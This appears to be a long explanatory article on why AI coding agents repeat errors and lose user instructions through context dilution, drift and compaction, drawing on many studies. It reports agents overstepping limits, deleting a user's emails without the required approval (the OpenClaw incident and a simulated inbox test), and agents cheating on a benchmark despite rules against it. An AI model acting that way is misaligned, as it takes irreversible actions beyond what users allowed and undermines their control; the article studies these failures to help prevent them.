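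Across 15 models and six tasks, including writing code and database queries, average performance fell from 90% when models received the complete instruction to 65% when they received it in pieces. The drop appeared even in conversations of only two turns. It came mostly from inconsistency. The models' best attempts were only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task grew much wider.

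Laban and Hayashi found that models tended to propose full solutions too early, fill in missing details with guesses and then rely too heavily on those first attempts. The big differences between runs are consistent with results depending heavily on whether an early guess happens to be right. But the models also wrote overly long replies, and the 25-point drop combines all of these problems, so it doesn't measure the effect of wrong guesses alone. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the simulated user never told them that they were wrong.

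The same problem can make agents look stubborn. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents built on seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The decisive error typically came at step 7 of a 27-step run. A visible sign of trouble appeared about ten steps later, by which time the agent had usually done a lot of work that depended on the error.

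The researchers then looked at what agents did after the point where a run went wrong and never recovered. In 15% of the failed runs, the agent mostly kept repeating the same approach, and these runs accounted for 29% of the steps wasted after that point. In another 24%, the agent kept trying to fix the wrong problem, and these runs accounted for 39% of the wasted steps.

One of their examples looks very much like a pattern continuing. An agent using a Gemini model tried to run a command with `sudo`, a program that grants administrator rights, and the system replied that `sudo` was not installed. The agent used it again in its next two commands, with the same result. It then wrote that it would create the users "without sudo" but repeated its previous command, which still included `sudo`.

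Such runs alone can't show that the earlier commands caused the repetition, because an agent may repeat itself when it has no other approach to try or is still relying on a false assumption about its environment. False assumptions caused 31% of the deciding errors, more than any other cause.

Runs can also succeed despite errors, and 71% of successful runs included at least one error from which the agent recovered. Zhao and colleagues report that the agent responded to an error signal in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs before they became unrecoverable. Part of that difference is to be expected, since a run will usually fail if the agent ignores a serious error.

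### Does naming a mistake make it more likely?

Error messages and complaints often quote the mistake, which puts another copy of it in the context. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested the effect of this on six very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights. It measured how likely a model was to produce a particular failing tool call before the attempt, and again once the call and its error message were in the context.

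The record made the failed call more likely. Among four possible actions, its probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that gave no hint of whether the call had worked. This splits the change into two parts:

total change = effect of the call's own text + effect of marking it as failed

The text of the failed call accounted for 83% of the harm. Marking the call as failed made only a small difference, reducing repetition in one of the two test environments and slightly increasing it in the other. Adding an instruction not to repeat the call didn't reduce repetition. Replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect.

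These models are hundreds of times smaller than the ones in commercial coding agents, so the effect may be larger or smaller there. The practical suggestion is still easy to follow. A user can describe a fault without pasting the faulty code back into the conversation, unless the agent needs the exact text to find it.

A related worry is that an instruction not to mention something has to mention it. People who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) reports a similar rebound in language models immediately after such an instruction, and the rebound grew stronger when long or related text followed. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) used 2,500 prompts that each forbade one word and found that the instruction sometimes made that word more probable.

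But prohibitions often work. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), models mentioned a concept in 10% of their answers when the prompt didn't mention it, and in none when the prompt forbade it. Their answers did move very slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept. The shift was just as large when the prompt ruled out the concept without naming it, so the word itself can't have been the only cause.

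All three studies concern words and ideas in a reply, not what an agent does with files, so they give the programmer little reason to fear that "don't leave temporary files" will lead an agent to leave more of them.

### When a fresh start helps

The usual advice is to start a new conversation when one has gone wrong, and much of the evidence supports it. Most models solved problems better without a failed draft than with one, and they did better with a complete instruction in one message than with the same information spread over several.

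*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) presents a simple model in which an agent has a fixed chance of error at each step, and that chance is higher when a failed attempt is still in its context. According to Gumaan, fitting this model to results on real software bugs gave an error rate about seven times as high after a failure. Over 20 steps, an agent with a 1% chance of error at each step succeeds 82% of the time, while one with a 7.1% chance succeeds 23% of the time. However, tasks that defeat a first attempt are harder on average, so retries would fail more often even without the failed attempt in context.

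Deleting the failure also deletes whatever the agent could have learned from it. When Gumaan removed the failed call and let the small models try again, they repeated their exact mistakes 2.6 times as often and did not complete more tasks. They always chose their most likely action, so the same context produced the same action. A model that picks its words with some randomness may do better on another try, but its chances are the same as they were at the start. The programmer's agent would likewise lose the benefit of her correction.

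An agent may also need to see its failed attempt to know that it should give up. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) found that removing a failed exchange from the conversation could leave a model without the evidence it needed to stop.

Mistakes cause a further problem when the agent has changed something outside the conversation. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, studied agents that fill in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up a value for each square. They froze 319 tasks after an agent had entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then took over with different versions of the history, while the wrong value remained in the grid.

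With the original history, the models got 50% of the next few squares right. In most cases, those squares included the one the agent had filled in incorrectly. Adding a truthful note that identified the error and gave the correct value raised the score to 66%. When the researchers instead rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value in the first place, the score was 44%, lower than with the original history. If the models were only copying from the context, the rewritten history should have produced a higher score than the original. They may have treated the square as finished and not gone back to it.

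The note helped mainly because it supplied the answer. A note with only the correct value produced most of the gain, while a note that identified the error without correcting it had no clear effect. The rewritten history differed from the note in several ways besides being false, so the experiment doesn't prove that the falsehood caused the damage.

A second experiment from Pakhomov and colleagues is better evidence that the history has to match the environment. In AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, they froze a task just after the agent had changed a database. They then separately varied whether the change was actually in the database and whether the history recorded it as successful. The figures show how often GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then completed the task.

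| | Change is in the database | Change is missing |
|---|---|---|
| History reports success | 49% | 28% |
| History reports failure | 38% | 45% |

The models did better when the report was true, whether it reported success or failure. A false report of failure led them to repeat work they had already done. On tasks where the change added an entry to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the entry again in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, and in 4% after a true report of success. In a real system, this could place the same order twice.

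Pakhomov and colleagues edited conversation histories and did not test new conversations. A new conversation starts without the false claims about earlier work, but also without any record of that work, and the files are unchanged. If the programmer opens a new session and asks only for the next feature, the agent may find `search_test.py` still in the folder, take it for part of the project and even start maintaining it.

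She would do better to begin by briefly telling the agent that the search box works, that `search_test.py` is a leftover it should delete, and that it should remove any temporary files at the end of every task. This gives the agent the rule and the state of the folder without the record of the untidy job.

A fresh start makes less sense if the session contains a lot of good work and one small mistake, because correct drafts also influenced the models' later answers, and a new conversation would lose them. In that case, she could stay in the same conversation, have the agent fix the files and state plainly what has changed.

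## Why instructions lose force in long conversations

Suppose the programmer keeps one conversation open all day. She corrects the agent in the morning and it cleans up after several tasks, but by late afternoon it is leaving scripts in the folder again. Her correction may still be in the context but affect the agent less. Or the software may have shortened the conversation and left the correction out. Either can cause instruction drift, in which a model follows an earlier instruction less reliably as the conversation grows.

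### How a longer context dilutes a correction

A language model uses attention to combine information from earlier tokens. Each of its many attention heads scores every token in the context for relevance to the current step, and the softmax function converts these scores into weights.

An attention head's output is a weighted average of the information from all the tokens. The weights add up to 1, so every new token takes some weight from the others.

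Take an idealised head that gives each of the 20 tokens in a correction 50 times the weight of an ordinary token. In a context of 2,000 tokens, the correction's share of the attention is

(20 × 50) / (20 × 50 + 1,980) ≈ 34%

In a context of 200,000 tokens, its share is

(20 × 50) / (20 × 50 + 199,980) ≈ 0.5%

The head still gives the correction the same score as before, but it now averages it with about a hundred times as much other text. To keep a 34% share, each correction token would need about 5,050 times the weight of an ordinary one. Because softmax uses exponentials of the scores, the gap between a correction token's score and an ordinary token's would have to grow from 3.9 to 8.5. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves more generally that the gap must grow with the logarithm of the context's length.

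Real models partly offset this. Training can produce heads with much larger score gaps for text that matters, and *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) notes that long-context models widely use some form of rescaling by length. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes one version, which multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the length. If that factor left the example unchanged at 2,000 tokens, it would raise the correction's share at 200,000 tokens from 0.5% to about 5%. Sparse attention can go further by giving irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero, however many there are.

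The reply also depends on many heads in many layers, so a correction that gets 0.5% of one head's attention doesn't necessarily have 0.5% of the influence on the reply. The calculation explains why a longer conversation could weaken an instruction, but only experiments can show by how much.

### The first measurements

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, first measured the decline. They gave each of two copies of a chatbot its own standing instruction, such as "Always reply in French", and had the copies talk to each other for eight rounds. At each round they replaced the incoming message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and a short program checked whether the answer was in French.

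In 200 conversations of eight rounds each, Llama 2 70B followed its instruction less and less as the rounds went on, and the decline was significant. It also gradually adopted the other chatbot's instruction, which it could only have picked up from that chatbot's messages.

Li and colleagues then tracked how much attention one head in a smaller Llama 2 model gave to the instruction. The share stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns, whereas simple dilution would cause a smooth decline with every new token. They suggest that the model's own words add little new to the context, while another speaker's words can take it in new directions, but their proof covers only a simplified model. They hypothesize that attention decay causes drift, but their measurements show only that the two occur together.

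Changing the attention directly is a better test. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) added a constant to the attention scores of instruction tokens in every head. Across 15 tasks, this matched or outperformed the other methods tested for making a model follow an instruction. In the idealised case above, adding about 4.6 to the correction's scores would restore its 34% share of attention. But too much boosting made the models neglect other relevant text. Attention to an instruction therefore affects compliance, although dilution may not be the only cause of drift.

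### Fifty turns and newer models

Later tests used longer conversations. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,446 rules, such as "Don't use any pronouns", from real conversations and tested eleven models over 50 turns. A simulated user asked everyday questions, and a judge model checked each reply against the rules in force.

| How the user gave the rules | Average fall in accuracy from turn 1 to turn 50 |
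|---|---|
| One rule at the start | 26% |
| Three rules at the start | 38% |
| Up to three rules, added one at a time | 63% |
| A random mix of additions and replacements | 27% |

The 63% overstates the effect of time, because those conversations began with one rule and ended with three. But once all three rules applied, accuracy was still lower than when the user had given all three at the start.

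Some of these losses could also have occurred because the software dropped the oldest messages, which might have included the rule, when a conversation outgrew the model's context window. That can't explain the decline in the random mix, where the user had stated every active rule within the previous 15 turns.

When the user replaced a rule with a new one, accuracy returned to its first-turn level, even at turn 41. Dilution alone doesn't easily explain this, because a rule given at turn 41 already shares the context with forty turns of other text. A rule's distance from the current request therefore seems to matter as well as the total length of the context. However, accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than it had at the start, so the earlier conversation still had some effect.

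The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% with one rule at a time or the random mix, but 25% and 40% in the two tests that required it to follow three rules. It was the only proprietary model, so *SEQUOR* provides little evidence about the strongest models. Training can reduce drift. According to *When Instructions Change* (2026), standard Qwen3 models lost 16 to 33 points over 30 *SEQUOR* turns, while a version trained to keep track of changing instructions lost three points.

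Coding agents show a similar decline. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found that compliance with a deliberately trivial rule tended to fall as an agent wrote more code within a session, at a rate that varied with the task. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested how models behaved when they continued from snapshots of the context taken at various points in long, real coding sessions. Even frontier models drifted from their usual manner as assistants, though this is not the same as breaking a user's rule.

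### Rules that hold and rules that fade

A model can keep following one instruction while increasingly breaking another. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents in a simulated debugging job three formatting rules about what to include and five about what to leave out. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16. In the same conversations, it always followed a rule to include an incident number. Gemma 4 31B almost never broke a rule in 363 trials, so this decay isn't universal.

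One possible reason is that each reply with an incident number adds another example of the rule to the context. A reply without bullet points is a less obvious example, and once the model slips, its bullet points become examples of the wrong behaviour. The study tested only formatting, but if the same is true of actions, the programmer might do better with "list and delete your temporary files before you report" than with "don't leave temporary files".

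A rule can also lose force while the model can still recall it. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models a research brief with firm constraints, then asked them over several turns to make their proposals more novel and add components. After each of the first five turns, he made a separate copy of the conversation and asked the model to restate the constraints. The final restatements were 97.3% accurate on average, and most of the errors came from a limit on reply length.

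Many of the final proposals nevertheless departed from the brief. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share of runs in which a model restated the constraints correctly but didn't fully comply with them ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. Most of the departures Opus identified stretched a constraint rather than plainly breaking it. Human raters found outright violations in 36.6% of proposals written after pressure, compared with 7.7% of those written in a single turn.

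These conversations had only six turns, and most of the drift from the brief came from the user's requests. When the user wrote only "Continue" for the same number of turns, the proposals stayed closer to the brief. This resembles the knowing-doing gap more than dilution, because the model could recall the constraint when asked, but requests to add one more component moved the proposal away from it.

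### Reminders, and whether drift levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift settles at a stable level rather than accumulating until the model loses its instructions. They had three small or medium-sized open models play customers with fixed goals, such as exchanging a product. At each turn, they compared the model's probabilities for its next words with those of GPT-4.1, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

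The divergence stayed within a fairly narrow range during the conversation. When the researchers restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7, average divergence fell by 6–12%. A judge model's ratings of how well the replies fitted the customer rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5. In a separate writing task, Llama 3.1 8B was limited to 130 words but wrote 170 and then 160 as the user asked for a more conversational style and a personal anecdote. After a reminder of the limit, it wrote 125 words.

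To estimate the stable level, Dongre and colleagues related the change in divergence *D* from one turn to the next to its current value:

*D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ = *a* + *b* *D*ₜ

The divergence stops changing on average when *D* = −*a*/*b*. With reminders, the estimate of this value fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B in the writing task, but rose slightly for the 70B model, from 14.8 to 15.7.

The slope *b* was negative for every model, which Dongre and colleagues interpret as a force that pulls the model back towards its goal. But most of the slopes were close to −1, which random variation around a fixed average would produce without any such force, because an unusually high reading is usually followed by a lower one. The results support levelling off, at least over the ten or so turns in these tests. They don't show that the level is good, and the customers averaged less than 3 out of 5 without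 reminders.

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Every four turns, four judge models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average rating kept falling to the end of the 28-turn conversations, from 27.5 to 7.6.

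The two studies measured different things. Leins and colleagues also point out that in a customer-service conversation, the other party keeps mentioning the order or the flight, which reminds the model of its goal, whereas the student's friend never mentioned the assigned symptoms. If this explains the different results, a coding agent should keep track of the purpose of its current task better than a rule about temporary files, because the files and test results it reads keep referring to the task.

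Leins and colleagues also compared when to intervene and what to say. Some reminders followed a fixed schedule, and others appeared only when the student's rating had moved far enough from its starting point.

| Content of the reminder | Timing | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|
| Two general sentences about staying in character | Fixed | 22% |
| Two general sentences about staying in character | Triggered by drift | 27% |
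| The full description of the student | Fixed | 35% |
| The full description of the student | Triggered by drift | 38% |
| A new instruction about the behaviours that had drifted | Triggered by drift | 87% |

Triggered reminders had no clear overall advantage over scheduled ones, although the software typically sent more of them. A triggered reminder can only arrive after the model has drifted, while a scheduled one can arrive earlier. The content of a reminder mattered much more than its timing. The tailored instruction worked best, at least partly because it identified what had gone wrong. Leins and colleagues didn't test it on a fixed schedule, so they can't fully separate the effect of its content from that of its timing.

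The effects were also short-lived. With the fixed schedule, ratings hardly changed over intervals with a reminder and fell by about five points over intervals without one, although these include the decline at the start. Each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply. A user's reminder normally remains in the conversation, so its effect might last longer.

These results support giving a specific reminder just before it is needed. "Remember my instructions" is like the two general sentences, while "you left `search_test.py` behind, so list and delete any temporary files before you report" identifies the fault and the action. Software can insert such reminders automatically. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent that adds short reminders when it detects particular events. In early trials, models complied noticeably more often when the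 software labelled the reminders as user messages rather than system messages.

Asking the model to write its own reminder is less dependable. In one version of Kruthof's experiment, the models stopped twice to reflect on the brief, which reduced violations for some models but not others. An agent that restates the rule in its apology produces much the same kind of text as those reflections.

### What happens during compaction

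A weakened correction is still in the context, and a user can often revive it by repeating it. Compaction can remove it altogether. The details differ between products, but the usual procedure has four steps:

1. The software counts the tokens in the context and starts compaction at a set threshold, often 90–95% of the context window.
2. It sends the conversation to a model with a request for a summary.
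3. It discards the conversation and starts a new context with the system's instructions, the summary and a message telling the agent to continue.
4. When that context fills up, the software repeats the process, so the next summary is partly a summary of the first.

The user may not notice any change, because the session continues and the agent still appears to know what it is working on. But if the summary left out her correction, the agent produces its next output from a context that no longer contains it.

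Summaries of long conversations leave little room for details such as the user's instructions. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models summarize histories of about 100,000 tokens, and the typical summary was between 350 and 860 tokens long. Summaries of much shorter histories were nearly as long, so a longer conversation leaves less room for each thing the user said.

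Wang and colleagues first tested this on a simulated inbox. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but told it "don't act until I tell you to". When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it and prompted the agent to continue, but the prompt did not authorise any deletions.

In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, when its conversation history was replaced with a summary, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. The summary omitted the instruction to get approval in 75 sessions, and the agent violated it in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions where the instruction survived (8%). Restating the instruction straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have happened because some summaries described the task as deleting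 emails, when the user had asked only for suggestions.

### How often summaries lose an instruction

For a broader test, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 standing instructions, such as not to send emails on the user's behalf, and inserted each into 50 long histories. This gave 750 cases in each of three settings: chats, agents using tools and long research tasks. They call these instructions side constraints, because removing one leaves the main task intact but changes how the model may carry it out.

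On average, the methods preserved only 17% of the instructions, but they differed widely. One keeps only the last five turns, so it has almost no chance of preserving an instruction from the beginning. In tests on longer histories, GPT-5.4 mini with the same summary prompt preserved 98% of the instructions in the research setting but only 6.7% in the chats. The chats consisted of many separate conversations joined together, which probably made them unusually hard to summarise.

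Wang and colleagues also measured later compliance by asking questions that offered two actions, one of which violated the instruction. The figures below show how often gpt-oss-120b chose the permitted action. The same model had written the summaries, using Anthropic's standard prompt.

| What the model received | Agent tasks | Research | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history without the instruction | 46.1% | 49.1% | 51.2% |
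| Full history with the instruction at the start | 65.1% | 70.7% | 59.2% |
| Summary of that history | 58.5% | 53.9% | 54.6% |
| Summary with the instruction added at the end | 98.3% | 94.5% | 93.6% |

The table shows the effect of an instruction losing influence separately from the effect of its removal. In the agent tasks, the model complied 98.3% of the time when the instruction followed a short summary, but only 65.1% when it came at the start of 100,000 tokens. The instruction had already lost much of its force before compaction, which lowered compliance by another 6.6 points.

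Compaction reduced compliance more when the model could act freely with tools than when it could only choose between two answers. On a subset of six instructions, compliance was 73.4% with the full history and 31.8% after compaction. It rose to 99.7% when the instruction came after the summary.

Users can make an instruction somewhat more likely to survive summarisation. Summaries usually preserved an instruction more often when it came later in the conversation. Repeating it also helped, though most of the gain came within the first ten repetitions. Introducing it with "This is an important constraint" raised the survival rate in agent tasks from 9% to 22% for one of the summarisers. Specifically prompting the summariser to preserve standing instructions raised the rate in chats from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for a Qwen3 model, so most instructions were still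 lost.

Wang and colleagues got much better results by having a small model, Qwen3.5 9B, read each user message as it arrived and copy any standing instruction to a separate list. The software then added the list to the end of every summary. This preserved 90–95% of the instructions and raised compliance from about 54% to 93–96%. The model has to distinguish standing instructions from one-off requests, so that "keep this one short" isn't applied to every later reply. Its prompt tells it to leave out doubtful cases.

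A separate list also helps systems that select old messages by topic instead of summarising them. A rule such as "begin every reply with the letter O" has nothing in common with a question about sport, so a search for relevant messages will miss it. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps standing instructions apart from the rest of the conversation. In tests on small models only, removing this feature lowered the system's score for following instructions from 8.18 to 1.95.

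### Why benchmark scores can miss the loss

The developers of a coding agent might not notice that its summaries lose instructions. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (October 2026), Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions from the SWE-chat collection and identified 269 requirements that users had stated before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the requests for features, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, such as "Delete temporary files before finishing", and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

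The 81% survival rate in the real sessions and the 17% in the earlier study are for different kinds of requirements. The largest group in the real sessions described features, which a summary of the work would usually mention. Wang and colleagues tested only side constraints, which they inserted into mostly unrelated histories. Among instructions about how to work, about 64% survived in the real sessions. With a judge model from another company, the measured overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%, so these figures are approximate.

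Salle and colleagues also ran agents on long tasks and varied how early compaction started. Some runs with the OpenAI models involved 15 or more compactions. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. With early compaction, the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 instead of about 0.60 on a test of reproducing research papers, but its scores on a programming test stayed about the same.

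That programming test came with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the models were explicitly told to include constraints that should persist. Models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. The omissions don't explain why agents started to cheat, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

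Salle and colleagues argue that benchmarks hide the loss because the task is fixed and the agent's work stays on disk. An agent that has forgotten what it built can read the files again, but it can't recover a rule that existed only in the conversation, which is one reason to save rules in a file. The agent can also keep working without the rule, though not without the goal, and a score for the finished program usually doesn't measure whether the agent followed the rule.

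### An agent that said it remembered

Wang and colleagues based their inbox experiment on a real incident. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, wrote on X that she had told OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to confirm before acting, then watched it delete emails from her inbox. Business Insider reported that she had to run to her computer to stop it. By her account, the agent lost her instruction when it compacted its context.

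When she asked whether it remembered the instruction, it replied: "Yes, I remember. And I violated it."

The agent's apparent admission doesn't necessarily show that it knew the rule while it was deleting the emails, because Yue's question had just restated the rule and put it back into the context. A model could produce the same reply whether the instruction had been there all along or had returned only with her question. This is an inference from how models generate text, and Yue herself attributes the deletions to compaction. The experiment by Wang and colleagues makes her explanation plausible, because their agent behaved the same way under similar conditions, but it can't establish what happened in her inbox.

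She could have learned more by asking a question that didn't contain the answer, such as "What did I tell you about acting on my emails?" If the agent could state the rule correctly, the rule was probably still in its context, but the agent hadn't followed it. If it couldn't, compaction was the more likely cause. The programmer can ask the same kind of question about temporary files before she starts the next task, and repeat the rule if the agent doesn't know it.

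## Carrying a correction into a new session with notes and memory

When the programmer closes the program for the night, her correction survives only if it was saved. Guo and colleagues ran the most direct test of what happens next, tracking security flaws from the session in which an agent fixed them into later sessions.

### Following a fix into the next session

The experiment ran three coding agents (Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code) on the same fairly small open model, Qwen3.6, so the results don't show how Codex or Claude Code would perform with their makers' own models.

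The agents wrote short Python programs, which were checked with two sets of tests. Functional tests check that the code works as intended, and security tests check that it withstands a particular kind of attack. The researchers classified flaws by the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of software weakness, and grouped variants of the same programming problem into task families.

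They built 14 chains of tasks, and each chain ran as follows:

1. The agent writes code that works but fails its security tests.
2. The researchers show it the failing tests, without naming the flaw, and ask for a fix. The chain continues only if the new code passes both sets of tests.
3. The agent works on zero, three or six tasks that involve other types of flaw.
4. The agent attempts two tasks that invite the original type of flaw, one from the same family as the first task and one from a different family. It attempts each five times.

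For the programmer, a later task from the same family would be another date bug, and a task from a different family might involve a test server that the agent should shut down.

Guo and colleagues measured three things. The fix rate is the share of first tasks on which the agent removed the flaw without breaking the code. The recurrence rate is the share of later attempts in which it introduced the same type of flaw again. The retention gain shows how much of that the fix prevented:

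retention gain = rate of the flaw with no earlier fix − recurrence rate

A gain of zero means the earlier fix did not change how often the flaw appeared. If the flaw never returned after the fix, the gain would equal the rate at which the flaw appears without an earlier fix.

The agents fixed the mistake in 36 of the 42 combinations of chain and agent (85.7%). In new sessions, the mistake recurred 26.7% of the time, compared with 27.5% with no earlier fix, so the retention gain was 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. The agents' memory features were switched on, but none had saved anything about its fix, so each new session was practically identical to one with no history.

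The next table shows how often the flaw appeared under other conditions, averaged over the three distances from the fix.

| Condition | Same family | Different family |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier fix | 36.7% | 18.3% |
| New session after the fix | 34.0% | 19.5% |
| Same session as the fix | 15.5% | 23.0% |
| New session, with a note the agent wrote when asked | 14.6% | 15.4% |

Keeping the fix in the same session more than halved how often the mistake recurred on variants of the original task, and most of that benefit remained six tasks later. A note did just as well in a new session. Neither had an effect distinguishable from chance on tasks from a different family.

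The wording of the notes probably explains part of this. When asked to record what they had learned, the agents wrote a note in 28 of 36 cases, but 13 of those notes tied the lesson to functions or data fields that existed only in the original task, much as "delete `date_test.py`" applies to only one file.

However, 14 chains is a small sample, and the researchers chose first tasks that all three agents failed especially often. Their preliminary study of 135 fixes found more transfer. It measured how often the agents wrote working, secure code on the task right after a fix. When that task came from a different family and the fix was still in the session, the rate rose from 52.6% to 67.4% for Codex and from 54.3% to 70.9% for Claude Code, but stayed at 60.0% for Qwen Code. So lessons can carry over to a different problem, but much less reliably than to a variant of the old one.

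### How specific a lesson has to be

Guo and colleagues also gave the agents six levels of guidance, from less to more detailed, in new sessions with no earlier fix. The examples in the table are for a task that stores users' data in a cache, where an attacker could fill the computer's memory.

| Guidance | Example | Attempts with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.5% |
| One-line reminder | Follow best practices for security | 25.3% |
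| All 218 published principles | Includes a rule to validate the length of data | 24.2% |
| Only the relevant principles | Validate the range and length of data | 23.3% |
| Principle restated for a class of code | When code adds callers' data to a long-lived store, limit the number and size of entries | 16.7% |
| Guidance for this task | Store the data only while the cache is below a fixed size, otherwise return False | 6.9% |
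| Description of the model solution | Gives the exact limits that the solution uses | 8.1% |

The published principles come from the OWASP Foundation, which issues security advice for developers. A published principle directly addressed the flaw in 19 of the 27 later tasks, but neither the full list nor the relevant extract measurably reduced the flaws. Restating a principle for a class of code did reduce them, because the restated version specifies where the rule applies and what the code must do there. Guidance written for each task worked best, but someone who already knows the flaw has to write it.

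The programmer has the same choice. "Keep the project tidy" is a published principle, and "delete `date_test.py`" applies to only one task. A rule for a class of situations would be "when you create a file or start a process only to test your work, remove it before you report that you have finished".

### Rewriting principles and testing them

The paper's system, PRECEPT, produces such rules automatically from a library of published principles. It gives each principle separate fields for the situation where it applies, the check that must hold, and the behaviour that must remain allowed. For temporary files, the last field might read "keep tests and logs that the user asked for", to prevent the agent from deleting too much.

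The system then repeats a four-step cycle:

1. The agent attempts 507 training tasks with the current library available.
2. Separate copies of the same model look for the cause of each failure. The library may lack a principle for the situation, the agent may not have opened the right document, the check may have missed the problem, or the principle may have been so strict that the code rejected valid input.
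3. The system drafts a revision that fits the cause and states it for a class of code. An automatic check sends back drafts that reuse a training task's names or details.
4. The agent attempts tasks again with and without the revision. The system keeps the revision if these fresh attempts meet a statistical standard for improvement and the amount of working code doesn't fall clearly below a set minimum.

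One principle about web redirects was general at first, and the agent's code would send visitors to any address. A revision added a check, but some external addresses still passed, so the system had to tighten the check.

The check in step 3 flagged 147 of the 338 drafts in the three main runs. Models seem prone to writing lessons about the last task, even when instructed to write for a class of code.

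Fresh attempts are important because some tasks fail partly through bad luck and would go better on a second try with any note or none. In a calibration, an earlier version of the acceptance rule approved 68% of worthless revisions when it used the runs that had prompted them, but 12% when it used fresh runs. Similarly, a user who adds a note after a bad session and then has a good one may be wrongly crediting the note for the improvement.

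Recurrence in new sessions fell to 11.5% with the finished library, compared with 15.0% with the agents' own notes. On task families the system had never trained on, the share of the agents' working code that was secure rose from 79.7–81.9% to 97.1–98.5%, and the agents wrote at least as much working code as before.

The libraries behind that 11.5% each drew on failures across hundreds of training tasks, not on a single correction. Those tasks covered the same types of flaw as the chains, and each library took between 35,600 and 46,400 attempts to produce. The agents in this comparison also received the library only at the later task. When they had it from the start, they wrote secure code in all five attempts at the first task in 20 of the 42 combinations, so there was no mistake to correct. In 17 others, they still made the mistake and then fixed it, and the recurrence rate was 24.5% with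 the library and 32.0% without. The library was less effective at preventing repeats in these cases, where it had not prevented the original mistake.

A learned principle can also be too broad. One such principle was to fill in text templates with a particular Python command. This worked on the tasks the principle came from, but other tasks used double braces around their placeholders, and the command left extra braces in the output, as in "Hello, {Alice}!". When Codex opened this principle on those tasks, its code failed the functional tests 72% of the time, compared with 33% otherwise.

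Guo and colleagues compared PRECEPT with other methods that write lessons from experience, including ACE (agentic context engineering), which builds up a "playbook" through small, itemised edits. ACE raised the secure share of working code to 84.9–87.7%, but the agents wrote less working code. Only 35.0–37.5% of attempts were both working and secure, no better than the 36.9–41.7% without guidance. PRECEPT reached 47.8–50.6%. The comparison is weak evidence about how well ACE works elsewhere, because PRECEPT's developers ran it on a goal for which ACE was not designed, and ACE learned from single model replies instead of full agent runs.

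The gains disappeared on features for real software projects. Without guidance, 13.5% of Codex's working code was secure, compared with 13.0% when it had a library that PRECEPT had developed on such projects. Avoiding about half of the failures the researchers examined required knowledge of how the particular project enforces security, which general principles don't contain. The jobs were also much longer, with a median of 108 tool calls instead of 9, and the library made up only 0.11% of the text the agent read. In 10 of 30 failures, Codex never opened the library, and it went back to the library after starting to edit in only 4 of the other 20. A rule that an agent reads once at the start of a long job evidently has little effect on what it does a hundred steps later, although the experiment was small and could have missed a modest benefit.

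### What instruction files change

A simpler way to save a rule is to put it in the agent's instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The agent then has the rule for every task, however the user words the request.

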